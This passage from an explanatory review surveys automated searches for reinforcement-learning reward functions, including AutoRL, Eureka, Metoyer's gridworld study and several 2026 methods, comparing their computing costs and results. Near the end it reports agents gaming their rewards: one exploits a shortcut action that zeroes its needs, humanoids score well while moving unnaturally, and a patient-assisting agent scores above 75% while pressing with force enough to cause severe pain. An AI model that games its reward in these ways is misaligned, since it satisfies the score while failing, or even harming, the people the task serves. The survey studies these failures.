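| 1 | 500 days | 1 | 500 | 999 |
| 10 | 50 days | 10 | 495 | 99 |
| 100 | 5 days | 100 | 450 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 12 hours | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 workers, the search chooses each reward using, on average, 90% as many earlier results as it would with one worker. The larger loss is in the number of successive corrections, shown in the last column. A single worker could test a reward, adjust it slightly and test it again hundreds of times, whereas 100 workers allow only nine such corrections. This loss is worth accepting to avoid a wait of more than a year. With 1,000 workers, the search would be random.

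Chiang and colleagues' program can start a new agent whenever a worker becomes free, without waiting for the rest of a round to finish. This keeps the workers busy when some runs finish early, but the program has to make each new choice without the results of up to 99 unfinished runs.

The trials in a complete list can be split among machines without losing anything, since no trial depends on another. Singh and colleagues could have divided the 10.8 million lives in one version of Boxes among any number of machines. In the gradient method, every life needs the reward that the previous life produced, so a second machine can't start the next life early. A search that uses far fewer steps may therefore not finish sooner if plenty of machines are available.

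### Two larger training runs

AutoRL's searches used little computing compared with the largest training runs of the same period. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning, beat the world champions in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI puts its training at about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. That is roughly 70,000 times the estimate above for the path-following search and 900,000 times the estimate for the point-to-point search.

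DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that training its R1 reasoning model took about 147,000 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the language model it started from. That is about 12 times AutoRL's 12,000 worker-hours, but a GPU-hour allows far more arithmetic. Each of DeepSeek's GPUs can do up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, one of them could do all the arithmetic of the point-to-point search in about 12 minutes, and of the path-following search in under three hours. In practice it would take longer, because a large GPU runs such small networks inefficiently and the program would still have to simulate 5 billion steps of driving.

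## What kept these searches to small tasks

AutoRL's navigation search used a tiny fraction of the computing behind the largest training runs of its day, so a general shortage of machines can't explain why reward searches were mostly limited to small grids, short drives and simulated bodies. Capture the Flag is the main exception. Several other explanations are plausible, and they overlap. Searches published since 2023 help test them because each relaxed some of the old restrictions and kept others.

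### A full training run for every candidate

The navigation robot's reward has six weights. Trying ten values of each, in every combination, would take a million trials. At 12 hours per trial, that is 12 million worker-hours, or about 1,400 years for one worker. Each extra weight multiplies the total by ten:

| Weights | Combinations of ten values | Time on 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 12 hours |
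| 4 | 10,000 | 50 days |
| 6 | 1 million | 14 years |
| 8 | 100 million | 1,400 years |

A random search can find good weight settings without testing every combination. If 1% of all settings work, the chance that 1,000 random trials miss every one of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, regardless of the number of weights. The difficulty depends on the share of settings that work, which shrinks fast if many weights have to be right at once. With six weights, 1 setting in 64 works if each weight only has to fall in the correct half of its range, but only one in a million works if each has to fall in the correct tenth.

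For the navigation robot, the share seems to have been fairly large. Chiang and colleagues list the weights that their search found for reaching a point, and Francis and colleagues later ran a second search with the same six terms on the same kind of robot:

| Term | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 16.1 | 62.0 |
| Distance to goal | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Collision | −0.12 | −57.9 |
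| Clearance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Step | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Turning | 0.15 | 0.415 |

The collision penalties differ by a factor of nearly 500, yet both searches produced good drivers. The two projects also differed in other settings, such as the goal radius, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it suggests that a search over these terms needs far fewer than a million trials. In Hungry-Thirsty, by contrast, only a narrow range of thirst penalties worked.

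The length of each run matters more on larger tasks. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that the designers of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 player, chose its reward weights themselves and changed them only a handful of times. They needed a detailed reward because an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly. But nobody could have repeated a training run of that size a thousand times. Mathewson thinks search and evolution could one day supply rewards without people, but that this "might take quite a long time".

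Singh and several co-authors moved from small grids to Othello and Atari with methods that change the reward within a single run. This also suggests that the computing needed for separate runs was an obstacle, but it doesn't explain why the searches that did use separate runs had so few weights to choose.

### Reward terms written by people

A search over weights can't add a term that nobody thought of. Mathewson gives an example from Sony's racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo. Its designers rewarded progress around the track and found that the agent would follow a faster car safely instead of trying to overtake it. They fixed this by adding a reward for passing.

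*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write rewards. It describes earlier automatic searches as limited to setting parameters in templates that people provided. This is true of AutoRL but not of Niekum's evolved programs or the curiosity programs of Alet and colleagues, which could take many forms.

Program search has its own difficulty with large tasks, which have many more inputs to choose from. Niekum's programs had four useful inputs, which make six possible pairs. In one of the tasks that Ma and colleagues used, two robot hands take the cap off a pen, and the situation is described by 417 numbers, which make 86,736 pairs. A random program will rarely pick the numbers needed to compare, say, the positions of a fingertip and the cap, but a person or a language model can find them by reading their names.

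*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives some direct evidence that the terms in a reward can matter more than their weights. The search covered twelve numbers that set the rewards for four general events in a gridworld: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or opening a box. On a task with several doors that the search had not used, agents trained with the winning reward mastered the task in 4 of 20 runs. They mastered it in all 20 with a hand-designed reward that specifically rewarded picking up the key and opening the locked door, along with other things such as new views. The hand-designed reward also differed in how often it would reward opening the door, so the choice of events may not explain the whole gap.

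The need for hand-written terms is a strong explanation for why these searches kept to small tasks. The relevant facts are obvious in a grid with food and water, but for a pair of robot hands, writing sensible terms is most of the work, and someone has to do it again for each new task.

### An objective that a program can score

An outer loop needs hundreds or thousands of scores, so a program has to produce them, and at least some early agents have to score above zero. In the task where a humanoid had to stand up, no early agent scored above zero until Faust and colleagues used height as the score. The same problem arose in *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where two robot hands had to lift a pot. A language model wrote the first round of rewards, and none of them produced a success. The model could still read the failed rewards and write different ones in later rounds, but a method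 like CMA-ES, which learns only from the ranking of scores, would have had nothing to learn from.

However, some very hard tasks, such as winning at Go or Dota 2, have simple objectives that a program can check. The lack of an automatic score therefore doesn't explain why researchers avoided large games when searching for reward functions, though it may well explain why they avoided tasks such as caring for a patient, where success is hard to define.

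### Luck in the winner's score

Suppose a thousand rewards are equally good, and agents trained under any of them complete 60% of their trips on average. Training is partly random, so agents vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent would complete about 76% of its trips. A new agent trained under the same reward would still complete 60% on average.

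Now suppose the rewards also differ in quality, again with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points, and the winner scores about 83%. On average, half of its lead comes from a better reward and half from luck, so new agents trained under the same reward would complete about 71% of their trips.

Metoyer's results show a similar drop. The search first scored each reward with three training runs on each of two tasks, then retrained the best three from CMA-ES and the best three from a random search, with ten runs per task. The average score of the CMA-ES finalists fell from 0.69 to 0.56, probably in part because some had been selected after lucky first runs. That can't explain why the random-search finalists rose from 0.57 to 0.63, but the new random seeds may have suited them better.

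Language models haven't removed the need to repeat searches. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) concludes that its method needs about ten complete searches to find a very good reward, because results vary so much between searches.

Luck in training can inflate a search's results, but it is a weaker explanation for the small tasks, because retesting the best rewards takes little extra computing. Metoyer's retraining took 120 runs, 8% as many as the search. AutoRL could have trained five new agents on each of its ten best rewards with 5% more computing. A designer who only wants a robot that drives well can skip retesting and keep the winning agent, even if its reward would not work again. Luck does more harm during the search, when a bad run can steer the program away from a good region. Repeating every trial fixes that but multiplies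 the computing for the whole search, so it is much more practical when the task is a small grid.

### Rewards fitted to one agent

The computing used in a search is easier to justify if many agents can use the reward it finds. A designer can't count on that, because earlier experiments showed that changing the discount factor or the learning algorithm can change which reward is best.

There is also good evidence of transfer. The curiosity programs worked both in a small grid and on a simulated ant. Metoyer's winning reward was far from ideal on the new task, but agents that used it averaged a 46% success rate over training, compared with 0.4% for agents that learned from the plain objective. AutoRL's rewards didn't have to transfer, because the trained agent itself could drive in new buildings.

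Changes to the environment can be more damaging than changes to the agent. Metoyer's reward works like a set of needs, and the agent is rewarded for reducing them. When Metoyer added an action that set all the needs to zero with no effort, average success on one of the original tasks fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved with the plain objective. Nothing in the search selected against this weakness, because the action didn't exist while the search was running. This makes a reward found by search risky to reuse, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from searching on a larger task.

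### Small worlds by choice

Niekum wrote in 2010 that Singh and colleagues wanted their gridworld work to study the nature and source of rewards, not to recommend search as a practical method. Niekum then chose the same small grid because it made the evolved rewards easier to analyse. These researchers weren't trying to solve hard problems, so the small grids are not evidence that the methods had failed on bigger ones.

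It isn't evidence that they would have succeeded, either. Niekum hoped that evolution would make larger searches practical, but tested this with at most four irrelevant inputs. The explanation also doesn't apply to AutoRL. Its designers wanted a working robot and had Google's computers, but still searched over only six reward weights for the task of reaching a point.

### Eureka: faster simulation and better proposals

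Eureka changed two things at once. It had a language model, GPT-4, write complete reward functions, and it trained the agents in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Ma and colleagues say that this can make training up to a thousand times faster. A search works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the agent can observe. It writes 16 reward functions.
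2. The program trains one agent under each reward that runs without errors, and scores the agents on the objective.
3. It writes a summary of how the score and each term of the best reward changed during training.
4. The language model reads that reward and the summary, then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with 80 candidates over five rounds. The total of 400 candidates was not dramatically fewer than AutoRL's 1,000. A search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors, or less than 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate on average. The resulting rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the 29 tasks, many of which involved two robot hands.

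Faster simulation alone would have made a much more ambitious version of AutoRL possible, although someone would first have had to write the reward terms. At 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate, 1,000 trials on robot hands would take at most 12.5 days on the same eight processors.

Ma and colleagues tested the value of writing new terms by comparing Eureka with L2R, an earlier language-model system that can only choose terms from a list people prepared. After 16 candidates each, Eureka was already ahead, although many of L2R's terms came from the experts' rewards. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of hand-written terms, because L2R weighted them all equally, and the purpose of AutoRL was to choose good weights.

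In another of their experiments, Eureka started from an expert's reward instead of its own first attempt, and it did better than both the expert's reward and the ordinary version of Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

Eureka also gets more information from each training run. AutoRL's search received one number per agent, while Eureka's language model also receives details about individual reward terms, which can show, for example, that one term never changed during training and is therefore useless. When Ma and colleagues removed these details and left only the score, performance on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

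Agents still had to be able to reach the objective during training. Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen, but agents trained on that task from scratch couldn't complete a single cycle, so Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions.

### Comparisons with equal numbers of trials

Eureka's results don't show how much of the improvement came from the language model's first proposals and how much from the later rounds. Several studies have tested this by holding the number of candidates fixed.

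Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than one round of 32. Chang and colleagues also had more success with several rounds. The success rate at opening the pen was 39% with one round of 16 candidates and 60% with five rounds of four, which is only four more candidates in total.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found a smaller benefit from feedback when it tested Eureka's method on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. With 16 candidates, feedback from earlier rounds helped on three of the harder tasks and made little difference on the other seven. With 80 candidates, a search in five rounds of decreasing size had a success rate only 0.01 higher than a single round with no feedback. Many of the tasks were easy enough for almost any method, but even on the three hardest the difference was only 0.02. Feedback therefore seems to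 matter most when a designer can run only a few trials.

The choice of search method also seems to matter less than individual papers suggest. Chang and colleagues gave their own method and Eureka 80 candidates each, and report average scores of 2.49 and 1.46, where 1 is the level of the experts' rewards. Most of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the expert's reward worked only 12% of the time. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods. REvolve did best on most benchmarks, and the other five performed similarly.

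Language models have less of an advantage when the reward function's terms are fixed and only numbers remain to be chosen. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), three language models did worse than CMA-ES on physical design problems and on a standard set of test functions with five variables. They tended to stay close to their best result so far instead of exploring. In *ERFSL* (2026), a language model given whole reward functions and their training logs had similar trouble with reward weights, changing them in small, haphazard steps and needing many rounds.

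Later rounds of reward design often add little, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights, which may explain the small gains.

Random search can be hard to beat, even with a numerical optimiser. Metoyer gave CMA-ES and random search 120 candidate rewards each and found no reliable difference between their winning rewards on the two tasks used in the search, though the CMA-ES winner did better on a new task. Metoyer suggests that only four choices mattered much, and that a random reward had a one in two chance of getting each right. If so, about 1 in 16 random rewards would get all four right, or seven or eight of the 120.

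None of these studies makes the most useful comparison, which would test a language model against an evolutionary program search like Niekum's using the same simulator and number of trials. The evidence that language models write better candidates is strong but indirect. Eureka found good rewards for robot hands with 80 candidates per search, and random programs with hundreds of possible inputs would be very unlikely to do so.

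### Fewer and shorter training runs

Other recent work reduces the computing needed to test candidates. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to search for learning algorithms instead of rewards, but testing those also takes a lot of computing. It gives about 230 candidates a short test of 50,000 steps, the best 18 a longer one, and only the best five the full test of three runs of a million steps each. This takes 87 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,330 if every candidate got the full test. Scores in the short test had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the final scores, so the screening is useful but will sometimes reject a good candidate, especially one that improves only late in training.

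*EvoNav* (2026) applies the idea to rewards for robot navigation, the same problem that AutoRL tackled. Its first stage checks whether each reward agrees with a set of rules about good driving, without training any agents. This takes minutes of ordinary processor time per generation. *EvoNav* runs full training only at the end, for the few rewards that remain.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) replaces the objective with demonstrations. Its program scores a reward by how well it separates situations in an expert's behaviour from other situations, so it can test a candidate without training an agent. It still trains an agent occasionally to collect new examples of failure. Finding a reward for one of four simulated bodies took about 2,000 calls to a language model. On the ant, agents trained under the resulting rewards scored between 5,707 and 6,085, compared with 6,239 for agents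 that learned from the benchmark's own reward. The method avoids much of the agent training, but it works only if an expert can already do the task.

These are the sizes of four recent searches:

| Search | Candidates | Machine time or price |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, one search | 80 rewards | Under 192 GPU-hours |
| Rewards for training a language model to reason | 50 rewards | About 40 GPU-hours |
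| *RLDISCOVER* | 230 learning algorithms | 87 GPU-hours |
| Metoyer, without a language model | 240 rewards | About $22 |

The second row comes from *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each candidate took 40 to 50 minutes on a single graphics processor. Metoyer's search included 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each, or 3.1 billion steps in total, more than half as many as AutoRL's navigation search. Each run cost about 1.4 cents, so the price of a full training run is no longer an obstacle for tasks of this size.

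Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided separate runs in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), which learned an agent's whole update rule from a population of agents. According to Metoyer, the rule also outperformed several existing algorithms on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, and a rule that Oh and others had discovered in toy environments in 2020 worked on Atari games. Results that transfer this well can justify a search that uses a great deal of computing. They also weaken the argument that training in small environments produces results useful only for small tasks.

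### The objective remains difficult

Language models and faster simulators have done much less to solve the problem of scoring agents. Instead of a programmed objective, some recent methods use a vision model to rate frames from a video of the agent. This works only if success is visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how well the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for a robot arm moving objects, 0.36 for robots assisting patients, and 0.26 for a walking humanoid. The last two correlations were probably lower because force and speed are hard to judge by eye. The researchers expect models to have the same difficulty.

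Programmed scores can also leave out something important. Nine of the 67 humanoid agents in the study reached more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. Another agent, trained to scratch a patient's itch, also scored above 75%, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.
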